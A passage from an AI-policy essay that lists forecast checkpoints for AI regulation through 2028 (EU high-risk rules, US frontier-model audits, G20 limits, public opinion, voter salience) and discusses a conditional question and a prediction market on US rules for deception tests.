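| 2 December 2027 | Whether Europe's high-risk rules take effect | A second long delay would suggest that companies can keep putting the rules off |
| End of 2027 | Whether Congress has required audits and incident reports for frontier models | If not, the undershoot will have outlasted a change of party control |
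| End of 2027 | Whether the G20 has agreed on limits that inspectors can verify | A statement of principles alone would leave rivalry largely unchecked |
| Pew's 2028 survey | The share of Americans more concerned than excited | Below 45% would support the Tech Panic Cycle, and above 60% would count against it |
| November 2028 | The share of voters who name AI as the issue that decided their vote | 10% or more, up from 1% in 2026, would mean politicians could no longer safely ignore it |

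A conditional question belongs with these. If AI causes a disaster that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, will the United States pass a law on advanced AI within a year, and would that law have made the disaster less likely? Passing a law that would not have made the disaster less likely would mean that alarm had produced strict rules against the wrong danger.

Barnett proposed a similar test in the discussion that followed the 2023 essay, arguing that whether governments can adjust their rules as evidence arrives matters more than whether today's rules are strict enough. Barnett also turned the forecast about deception tests into a question with explicit conditions on Manifold, a prediction market. Traders can bet on whether the United States will adopt rules on these tests before 2035.
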